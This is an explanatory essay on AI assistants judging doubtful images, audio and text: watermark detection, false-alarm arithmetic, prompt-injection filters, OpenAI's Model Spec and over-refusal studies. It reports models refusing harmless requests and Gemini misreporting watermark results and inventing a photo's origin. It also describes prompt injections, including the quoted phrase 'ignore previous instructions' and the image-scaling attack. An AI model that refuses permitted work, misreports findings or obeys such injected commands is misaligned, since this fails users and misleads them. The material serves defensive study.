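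SynthID, a Google watermark, makes a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. It holds less information than a signed record but survives more handling. In July 2026 it exposed a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had screenshotted the image and passed it between platforms, as The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports.

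A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool processed the file, but it doesn't show what the tool did. Alimardani and Rigot warn against equating AI with fakery because AI editing now appears in real photographs. Detectors can also be wrong. In October 2026, Full Fact found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector.

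Failing to find a watermark proves much less. The public checker Google announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) recognises pictures and videos from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Suppose 100 of 200 pictures are AI-generated, and a checker finds a watermark in 30 of them and in none of the genuine ones. Of the 170 pictures with no watermark found, 70 are still fakes, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fake only from 50% to 41%. A missing signed record is similarly weak evidence that a picture is fake, since many genuine photographs lose theirs or never had one. OpenAI's checker therefore gives no definite result when it finds nothing.

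An assistant can also misreport a test result. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about an image the White House had posted, Gemini first said that markers showed manipulation with Google's AI, but in a third test it said the image was not made with Google's AI. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) describes Gemini apparently mixing up watermark results for different files in one chat. OpenAI's interface for developers returns the signed record and the watermark as two separate findings, and an assistant could show these to the user unchanged instead of relying on the conversation to preserve them.

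Records made at the moment of capture would do more to show that material is genuine than any detector of fakes. Alimardani and Rigot want cameras and editing software to create these records by default, and platforms to stop removing them on upload. They also warn that a record identifying a witness can endanger that person, so they favour apps that let people control which identifying details stay with the evidence.

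### Three findings instead of one verdict

"Is this real?" combines three questions that need different evidence: what the picture or recording shows, what its origin data indicate, and what independent reports confirm. A calibrated answer would address each separately, because an assistant can be nearly certain about one and know nothing about another.

An assistant can recognize that a picture is fake or misattributed and still be wrong about its origin. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading a generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly said that the image was generated or edited and correctly named everyone in it. It then added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at a club in Florida. Novak could find no such photograph,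 and Gemini's link led to a different picture. The two correct answers made the invented one more believable. NPR (2025) reported a similar error, in which ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that a picture was not from the Israel–Iran war but attributed it to the wrong military operations.

For the market fire, a good assistant would say that the video shows a large blaze at a market and that news reports from 2020 show the same fire in the United Arab Emirates. It would also say that the video has no origin data, which is common and doesn't show whether the footage is genuine. The user would learn that the footage is genuine but the caption is false, which a verdict of "real" or "fake" would not convey. If the assistant also thinks the flames look artificial, it can mention that as an impression and give it about as much weight as the portrait results justify.

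For the daughter's message, the assistant can report that a voice asks for money urgently and that the file has no watermark or signed record. It can also report that nothing outside the message confirms who sent it, since no newspaper will have covered it. Outside confirmation is also missing in the first hours after a real disaster, before reporters have checked anything. An assistant should then say when it searched and leave the question open, because there will be no reports yet on either the genuine footage or the fakes.

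## How many false alarms would suspicion cause, and what do they cost?

An assistant that doubts pictures and recordings will sometimes doubt genuine ones. If attacks are rare, nearly every warning from today's detectors will be a false alarm. Such warnings are rarely worthwhile when the assistant is captioning a photo, but they can be worthwhile before a large payment, because a needless question takes a few seconds and a missed fraud costs thousands.

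### One attack in 10,000 images

In one test, the detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far built from 70 descriptions caught 92.85% of perturbed pictures and flagged 5% of unperturbed ones. A real assistant would probably do worse, because the test used tiny pictures and only one kind of attack, and the attacker didn't know about the detector. But suppose an assistant did just as well on a million images, of which 1 in 10,000 (an assumed rate) were adversarial.

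The million images would include 100 attacks, and the detector would catch about 93. It would also flag 5% of the 999,900 sound images, or about 50,000. A flagged image would then have a 93 in 50,088 chance of being an attack, which is about 0.19%. In general,

P(attack | flag) = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

where r is the attack rate, T is the share of attacks the detector flags and F is the share of sound images it flags. Here T/F is 18.6, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 18.6, whatever they were before. The result depends mostly on the attack rate:

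| Attack rate | Attacks caught per million images | False alarms per million images | Chance that a flagged image is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 464,250 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,285 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 929 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

If 1 in 10,000 images were an attack, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 10,800 unattacked images, instead of 1 in 20, for at least half its flags to be right.

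Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for programs that detect intruders in computer networks, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). His example was a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to look at the 1% error rate and forget how rare the disease is. The 2022 paper finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

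Test sets hide the false-alarm problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in an assistant's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their own detector, which had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, so 7.6% of its alerts were right. By the formula above, about 80% of its alerts would be right if half the test cases were attacks.

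The share of correct alerts also depended on how many of the harmless cases resembled attacks, ranging from 3.9% to 11.7%. A developer who tests on holiday photographs may therefore measure a much lower false alarm rate than users experience when they upload screenshots, scanned forms and heavily edited advertisements.

False alarms also add up over a task. If each image has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the chances are independent, a user who uploads five images has a 23% chance of at least one. With twenty images, the chance is 64%.

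### How common are attacks?

The best available count is of written instructions on web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the public web. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. If a detector for such instructions were as good as the one in the table, about 1 in 6,700 of its flags would be right.

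The true rate could be higher. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they missed commands with unusual wording and any that appeared only inside a picture. But about 70% of the instructions they found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, so an assistant that works from screenshots would never receive them. Counting perturbed photographs would be much harder, because searching for phrases wouldn't find them.

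Many of the instructions were not attacks on the reader. Roughly 4,000 seemed intended to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors, while about 1,500 were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation. An assistant's warning about a website's trap for automated visitors would be correct but probably useless to its user.

Telling real instructions from innocent text was difficult even for people with plenty of time. Khodayari and colleagues found 31,206 matches in the web snapshot and two other sources, and about half were harmless, often because they came from tutorials, documentation or news articles about such attacks. Google reported an "overwhelming number" of false positives when it scanned web pages for planted instructions, many of them from research papers and educational posts. False alarms of this kind affect some users more than others, so a security teacher preparing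 slides would get far more of them than someone looking up recipes.

Attacks aren't spread evenly either. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the snapshot. Most of the instructions came from the sites' own operators, but about 2,000 pages carried instructions in material supplied by others, such as job advertisements. An assistant that reads job applications or sellers' photographs deals with people who may gain by misleading it, so it could face an attack rate far above the average for the web. If 1 in 100 sellers' photographs were doctored, a flagged photograph would have a 16% chance of being an attack instead of 0.19%, so knowing where a picture came from can be as useful as a good detector.

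### When is a warning worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an input is bad, C the cost of a false alarm and L the loss that a warning would prevent. A warning wastes C when the input is sound, for an average cost of (1 − p)C. It prevents L when the input is bad, for an average benefit of pL. It is worth giving when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an assistant is about to pay an invoice from a photograph. If asking the user to confirm does 1 unit of harm through annoyance and delay, and a fraudulent payment does 10,000, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. A flagged image with a 0.19% chance of being an attack is far above that threshold. Over a million invoices, the 50,000 needless questions would do 50,000 units of harm, while preventing 93 frauds would avoid about 930,000.

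If the assistant is captioning a photograph and a wrong caption does 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. The 0.19% chance that an alarm is correct is far below that. The 50,000 false alarms still do 50,000 units of harm, while the 93 catches now prevent only 930.

At these costs, asking before every payment would roughly break even without a detector. A million questions would cost about a million units and prevent 100 frauds worth a million units in total. The detector is useful even though 99.8% of its flags are wrong, because it provides 93% of that benefit with 5% of the questions.

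The harm from a false alarm, C, depends on what the assistant does. If refusing to pay does 100 units of harm, because the user misses a deadline or has to start again elsewhere, the threshold for refusing is about 1%. The same flag then justifies asking a question but not refusing to pay.

L includes only the losses that a warning actually prevents. If users read one warning in fifty and click past the rest, L falls from 10,000 to 200 and the threshold rises to 0.5%, so even the payment question is no longer worth asking. In this example, users must act on at least 5% of correct warnings for the policy to be worthwhile.

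C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) uses the same reasoning to give a rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject an unclear one. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a rejection costs R and a right answer costs nothing. If the best available answer has a chance e of being wrong, giving it costs eE on average, so the machine should reject when e is greater than R/E. This is the warning threshold with C = R and L = E − R, because a rejection costs R when the answer would have been right and saves E − R when it would have been wrong.

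Suppose a wrong dose from the smeared medicine label is 100 times as bad as asking for another photograph. The assistant should then ask whenever its best reading has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, so it should ask even when a reading of "20 mg" is 97% likely to be right.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. In severe low light, the small model that Ferdous tested had an average stated confidence of 87% but was right 22% of the time. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as declining to answer, the model should decline whenever the chance of error is above 20%. Its average stated confidence implies a 13% chance of error, so it would answer, even though it was wrong 78% of the time.

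### Attackers respond to the policy

Attackers can change their behaviour when an assistant starts or stops issuing warnings, so a developer can't treat the attack rate as fixed. This differs from Axelsson's disease example, in which testing patients doesn't make the disease rarer.

Suppose a doctored invoice costs a fraudster $100 to prepare and brings in $1,000 if the assistant pays it. Without any check, each attempt earns $900. If the assistant flags 92.85% of such invoices and users always stop the payment when warned, an attempt brings in only $71.50 on average, less than it costs. Many fraudsters would give up. Almost every remaining flag would then be false, and the developer might conclude that the check never catches anything and remove it, making fraud profitable again. A count of correct warnings can therefore understate their value, because it leaves out the attacks they deterred.

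Attackers can also keep attacking but change their methods. If the assistant asks only about payments above $500, they can send invoices for $490. They can also study the detector and design attacks that evade it, which lowers T. In both cases the developer still gets as many false alarms but less protection, so a threshold based on past attacks needs regular revision.

### Filters that flag innocent text

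Many developers already use filters that look for embedded instructions in text before an assistant reads it. A developer could apply the same filters to words extracted from a photograph or transcribed from a recording. To find out how often they raise false alarms in practice, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools, and collected the 339 pieces of text that the tools returned when no attack was present. The table shows some of the fifteen filters in the study. The first two columns use each filter's normal setting, and the last uses a setting that limits false alarms to 1%:

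| Filter | Innocent tool outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% |

The PIGuard filter flagged a message that read "Password updated." and gave it the highest possible suspicion score. A system that stopped at every flag would have abandoned the user's task over a message confirming that a password change had worked.

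The filters with the fewest false alarms also caught the most attacks, so the bad filters weren't simply trading false alarms for security. Liu attributes the differences to training. PIGuard's training data included complete examples from another test, BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of attacks at the same 1% setting. Horizon-Labs did best on tool outputs because its developers had trained it on text of that form, but it caught only 37.7% of the attacks in BIPIA.

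False alarm rates on ordinary text poorly predicted those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of outputs from a simulated customer service desk. A filter that raises few false alarms on typed prose could likewise raise many on the broken lines and stray numbers in text extracted from a photographed receipt, though Liu didn't test that.

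Some filters flag innocent text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, whose innocent sentences each contain one, two or three of 113 such words. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors gave very high suspicion scores to many of the innocent prompts they blocked, so raising the threshold didn't help. But newer filters can avoid this mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two filters flagged none of the NotInject sentences, and the worst flagged 10.6% of those with three of the words.

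False alarms can harm people who never use the assistant. If a filter flags an honest CV, the applicant may lose the job without learning why. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents, including CVs. Two flagged every innocent CV and another flagged 99%, while two flagged none but missed every attack. Attention Tracker caught all the attacks but flagged 35% of the innocent CVs. If 10 of 1,000 applicants had hidden a command in their CVs, it would flag those 10 and about 346 honest applicants. Many recruiters would prefer the first version of Prompt Guard, which flagged almost no innocent CVs but missed 42% of the attacks, so it would catch about six of the 10 applicants who had hidden a command.

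*ResumeShield* (2026) reports detecting 94.4% of manipulated documents with no false alarms, which its developers gave the most weight because they affect genuine candidates. But the test included only 32 clean documents, and a filter that wrongly flags 5% of CVs would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them. In the same test, keeping the document's text separate from the assistant's instructions stopped every attack even with the filters switched off, which suggests a way to block attacks without accusing anyone.

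### Refusals of harmless requests

Vision-language models also refuse harmless requests that they misclassify as dangerous. These refusals differ from doubting whether a picture is reliable, but they show how caution that developers intended for one situation can spread to others.

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024) contains 300 harmless questions about pictures that might look alarming, such as a dinosaur sculpture or a poster against domestic violence. In one picture, a girl held a parrot and the user asked whether it was safe to "put it in a cage". Some models took "it" to mean the girl. The web version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of the questions, while the web version of GPT-4o refused 2%. Claude 3 Opus refused only 31% through Anthropic's API, so something in the web product other than the model itself probably contributed to the refusals.

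These models are long out of date, and later ones do much better on simple requests. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models on describing images of text. GPT-5 refused none of the images with harmless text, and 17 of the models refused less than 2% of them. When the text contained a harmful instruction, GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the images and GPT-5 refused 3%. Ren and colleagues wanted models to describe such an image and warn about its contents, but the best model did this only 12.9% of the time. Most either refused or described the image without a warning.

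Attaching even a blank image can change how often a model refuses requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, with and without a plain white image. Some models ran in two modes, making 22 settings in total. The image made models clearly stricter in 10 settings, and its effect was unclear or reversed in the rest. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. Its refusals of a separate set of harmful requests rose only from 90.1% to 96.8%, so the extra caution mostly affected harmless requests.

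A white rectangle and an ordinary photograph had much the same effect, so the models evidently weren't responding to anything wrong with the picture. Because the requests were deliberately borderline, everyday refusal rates would be much lower than these. But a developer who measured refusals on text alone would miss this effect.

Defences for spoken requests also make models refuse more harmless ones. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on ten open models, using 100 harmless spoken requests. The models refused 17.1% of the requests with no defence, 30.7% when a separate program screened the recordings, and 46.1% when the models were given a cautionary instruction. At the highest rate, an assistant would refuse nearly half the harmless requests of a person who talks to it because they can't type.

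Caution about unanswerable questions doesn't have to spread to other requests. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) told three open models to refuse if an image didn't contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. This raised refusal rates by 19–45 percentage points on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the images. Further training on examples had a larger effect, and with two of the training methods the models refused 84–95% of these questions without any instruction. Yet none of the trained versions refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image.

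That is encouraging, but describing a picture in general terms is an easy request. False alarms are more likely when a question is about a detail that is hard to see. The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained on blank and wrong images declined up to 25% of good images. In some of the versions that Suresh and colleagues trained, up to a third of replies combined a refusal with an attempted answer, so a user may not know which to believe.

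### Illusions in ordinary pictures

Models can also be too suspicious of what a picture shows. In a classic optical illusion, two equal circles look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. A model trained on descriptions of this illusion may have learned to answer that the circles are the same size. It will then be wrong about a similar picture in which one circle really is larger.

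Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested eight models on ten illusions and on altered versions that contained no illusion, such as lines of obviously different lengths or a duck that couldn't pass for a rabbit. The three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the simple drawings that Ullman had included only to check that they understood the questions. When the question falsely described the altered pictures as illusions, beginning with "In the following visual illusion", they misread nearly all of them.

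The problem was still severe a year later. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 kinds of illusion and on versions with the key feature inverted, which made the memorised answer wrong. They counted an answer as right only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the inverted ones. When the surrounding pattern that produces the illusion was removed, it scored 96.6% and 52.2%. So GPT-5 had some difficulty seeing the differences, but it did much worse when the familiar pattern was present. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger drop to memory overriding the picture. Other models failed for other reasons. The Qwen models, for example, seemed limited mainly by their vision.

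The newest results are much better, though they come from only two models. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some pictures were controls without the parts that cause the illusion. For 11 of the 13 illusions that involved choosing between two sides or "same", the models answered at least 86% of the controls correctly. When a control contained a real 10% difference, Sonnet found it at least 99% of the time, while Haiku found it 77% of the time without reasoning and every time with reasoning.

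Five figures still caused false reports. One control was based on the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs seem to mark the corners of a white triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outwards so that no triangle appeared, but the models reported one 90–100% of the time. They also described two static patterns as moving or shimmering after he removed the features that make people see motion. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning before they replied included the illusion's name and usual answer, which suggests that they recognised the figure and recalled what people say about it.

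The wording of the question greatly affected the models' answers. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, rather than which looked longer, the models gave the illusory answer between 0.4% and 13% of the time. Warning them not to be fooled by appearances also reduced illusory answers, but telling them that the picture was an illusion, or naming the illusion, did not. Asking specifically about what the user needs to know therefore seems safer than giving a general hint that a picture may be misleading.

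### Who bears the cost?

With a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who shows an assistant ten images a day would get a false warning about every other day, or about 180 a year. If 1 in 10,000 images were an attack, they would encounter one about every 2.7 years, after roughly 500 false warnings. They could reasonably stop reading the warnings long before then. If they then clicked past the one correct warning, they would bear the loss, even though they had learned to ignore warnings because so many were false.

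A warning on a trivial caption can thus make a later warning about a payment less useful, if the two look alike. The simple threshold formula leaves this out because it treats each warning separately. A developer could account for it by adding the expected loss from future warnings that users will ignore to C, which would raise the threshold especially for low-stakes tasks.

Companies that monitor their networks sometimes accept many false alarms on purpose. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system for detecting malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They advise against reducing the number too far, because the system might then miss real attacks, and recommend that human analysts sort through the alerts. That makes sense for a company with analysts, but most users of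 an assistant have nobody to sort their warnings. A bank or marketplace, however, could have its employees check flagged images before troubling a customer.

Attackers can also exploit suspicion by deliberately setting off alarms. If a shopping assistant skips any listing that appears to contain an embedded instruction, a dishonest seller could plant one in a rival's customer reviews. The rival would lose sales and the user would miss a good offer, even though the assistant never obeyed the instruction. In the AgentDojo recordings that Abbasi and colleagues used, 101 of the 2,294 successful attacks aimed to stop the assistant from completing the user's task. A stricter filter could make such attacks easier, particularly if a single flag makes the assistant abandon the task. Attackers would gain less if the assistant ignored the suspicious review and still considered the rest of the listing.

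Needless refusals are especially hard on blind people who rely on an assistant to describe pictures. If an assistant won't read a letter, a sighted person can read it themselves, but a blind person has to take another photograph, try another service or find someone to read it aloud, which may mean sharing something private. If the letter contains a threat, they need to know exactly what it says, but the DUAL-Bench results suggest that some models would refuse to describe it. A vague warning that an image "may have been altered" is also harder for blind people to use, because they can't inspect the picture themselves.

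Errors that an assistant doesn't flag are also more dangerous for blind users. A sighted user who hears "20 mg" can see the smear on the label and realise that the assistant is guessing. A blind user may have no reason to question the answer and may take the wrong dose. The same applies to anyone who can't check the original, such as a driver listening to a summary of a message or a traveller photographing a sign in a script they can't read.

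The threshold formula weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from an unmentioned error. Suppose a false alarm about a medicine label does a sighted user 1 unit of harm and an unmentioned error does 10, because the user would usually notice the error. The assistant should then warn when the chance of error exceeds 9%. For a blind user, suppose a false alarm does 5 units of harm, because checking means finding someone to help, and an unmentioned error does 500. The threshold falls to 1%, even though each false alarm does five times as much harm. These numbers are invented, but the threshold falls whenever the harm from an unmentioned error grows by a larger factor than the harm from a false alarm. A wrong detail about a holiday photograph does little harm, but warnings are still tiresome, so a blind user may want fewer of them there than a sighted user would.

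## What should an assistant say and do when it doubts an input?

An assistant that has good reason to doubt an input should tell the user what looks wrong, what could happen as a result and how to check. But developers shouldn't rely on these warnings for safety, because an assistant can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Limits on its actions, such as letting it pay only accounts already on file, protect the user whether or not it notices the attack.

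### OpenAI's rules for commands in pictures

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published instructions for its models, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its other instructions, those of developers who build products on its models, those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Images, recordings, attached files and tool results have no authority by default. The model must treat any command inside them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow such commands.

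Users often give a document authority without spelling it out. Someone who photographs a heating manual and asks an assistant to set the thermostat "as it says here" wants it to follow the manual, though probably not every sentence in it. For instructions in tool results, OpenAI lists four responses. They apply equally well to pictures, as these invented examples show:

| Instruction | Response | Example |
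|---|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it | A poster in a holiday photo tells AI systems to recommend a hotel |
| Clearly intended and low-risk | Follow it | A form that the user wants to fill in asks for capital letters |
| Possibly intended, but with serious side effects | Ask first | A photographed letter asks for a deposit to be sent to a new account |
| Anything else | Make a best guess and state the assumption prominently | A note on a shopping list says "double this", without saying what |

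The model also has to consider where the instruction came from and how much the user knows about it. OpenAI contrasts a project instructions file in the user's working folder, which probably deserves some trust, with a stray file in their downloads. It gives a random web page no trust.

Two of OpenAI's sample replies report suspicious content well. In one, a user pastes an article and asks for a summary to email to colleagues, but the last line of the pasted text is a request to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them. The assistant drafts the email, describes the extra request, and asks whether the user meant it or copied it by accident. In the other, a company's internal web page contains instructions for staff to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant names both instructions, explains why they are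 odd for an IT department, and asks before changing anything.

In other samples, the assistant does not report the suspicious text. When a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a link to their answers, the approved reply leaves out the link without comment. When a spam comment includes the claim that it is "definitely not spam", the approved answer is only "YES", meaning it is spam, because the developer allowed only yes or no. A developer who wants to know about attempts like the hidden command in the CV has to ask for reports and leave room for them in the output.

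OpenAI's rules also prohibit the assistant from enforcing laws or morality. If it suspects that an invoice is fraudulent, it should therefore tell its user rather than contact the police or accuse the supplier on its own initiative.

### A hedged answer or none?

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an assistant should express uncertainty when that uncertainty should change what the user does. The rules also rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

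The ranking doesn't settle when to hedge. As in Chow's rule for rejecting unclear characters, that depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. Give no answer a value of 0, a hedged right answer 1, and a hedged wrong answer −w. If the best reading has a chance p of being right, hedging is better than silence when

p > w / (1 + w)

Leaving out the hedge adds a gain g if the answer is right, since the user needn't check it, and an extra loss k if it is wrong. A confident answer is therefore better than a hedged one when

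p > k / (g + k)

The Spec's examples include a blurry pill bottle and a document with glare. For the bottle, suppose a hedged answer does nine times as much harm when the dose is wrong as it does good when the dose is right, so w is 9. The assistant should then give a dose only if its reading is more than 90% likely to be right. If g is 0.2 and k is 20, it should drop the hedge only if that likelihood is above 99%.

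Mistakes matter much less if the document with glare is a leaflet of museum opening hours. With w at 0.5, g at 0.2 and k at 0.3, the assistant should hedge when its reading is between 33% and 60% likely to be right, and answer plainly above that. With these invented values, a reading that is 80% likely to be right needs no hedge if it is of the leaflet, but the assistant shouldn't give it at all if it is of the dose.

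Declining is also more useful if the assistant asks for a better photograph. If that request has an average value of 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of being right needed to justify giving a hedged dose rises from 90% to 95%. The assistant can still give the parts it reads clearly, such as the drug and the pharmacy, then explain that blur hides the dose and ask for another photo of that line.

### The October 2026 revision

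On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty.

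Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, which suggests that a command in a picture still has no authority of its own. OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the 2025 edition listed it as an example under misaligned goals.

The rule about controlling side effects moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

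One high-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task shows signs of being a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The 2025 edition contained much the same rule. An assistant that suspects an invoice is part of an exercise therefore can't use that suspicion as a reason to pay it carelessly. A model can be wrong about what is real, as Gemini 3 was when it treated a newsletter about 2025 as fiction.

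The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a section on using context, such as earlier conversations and files. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of the section's examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The agent only has to compare the new details with the old ones, not detect tampering.

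Models do not fully follow these rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. When OpenAI tested models against earlier editions, it found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from safety to tone, so they are weak evidence of how models handle doubts about images. In the physics test by Pramono and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 seldom declined to answer unprompted, even when a wall hid the outcome.

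OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives some reasons for such gaps. Training can lag behind the rules, and a model may behave correctly in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. The company adds that expressing calibrated uncertainty may need different training methods from following instructions or respecting safety limits.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft places human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. If a company requires someone to approve changed bank details on an invoice and nobody replies, a model following this code would leave the invoice unpaid, even if it missed the deadline. OpenAI's invoice example likewise has the agent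 stop and ask. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### How people respond to a stated doubt

Small differences in wording can change what people do with a doubtful answer. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), Haley MacLeod and colleagues first observed and interviewed six blind or visually impaired people. When a caption didn't fit its post, participants tended to trust the caption and imagine details that would explain the mismatch.

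The researchers then tested different wordings online with 100 blind or visually impaired people. Participants were more likely to conclude that a mismatched caption was wrong when it emphasised the chance of error than when it emphasised the chance of being correct. "There is a 20% chance this is wrong" and "I'm 80% sure" contain the same information, but the first may make a listener more likely to question a caption that doesn't fit.

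Doubt also seems to affect people more when an assistant expresses it in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

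An assistant can also express doubt by listing several possible answers. Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). People labelled pictures with help from an AI that showed its best guess, a fixed number of top guesses, or a conformal set, which is a list that gets longer when the AI is less certain. On easy pictures, people using the sets were no more accurate than those using the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. The sets gave some advantage on pictures unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were short. A list of possible doses may therefore help a pharmacist if it has two entries, but probably not if it has nine.

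In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. A long forensic account of a suspicious image could also make a weak suspicion sound strong.

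Confident mistakes can also do lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues used a betting game to show that even a few answers with misleading confidence lowered people's trust and performance, and that both recovered very slowly.

These experiments concerned ordinary errors, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings of manipulation. They suggest that short first-person doubts about a particular answer work better than a general disclaimer, but only if the assistant expresses more doubt about wrong answers than right ones. Otherwise, people who listened to it would reject more of both.

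### When the user and the model have different pictures

A user who checks an assistant's doubt by looking at the original photograph may see a sharper picture than the model received, because assistants often shrink large images first. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 12 million pixels, while the Gemma 3 model described earlier takes in about 800,000, so each pixel it receives stands for about 15 in the original.

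Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) showed that attackers can exploit the step in which AI systems shrink images. The security firm made images that looked harmless at full size but contained a readable command once a system had shrunk them. The attack worked on the AI service Genspark and several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone.

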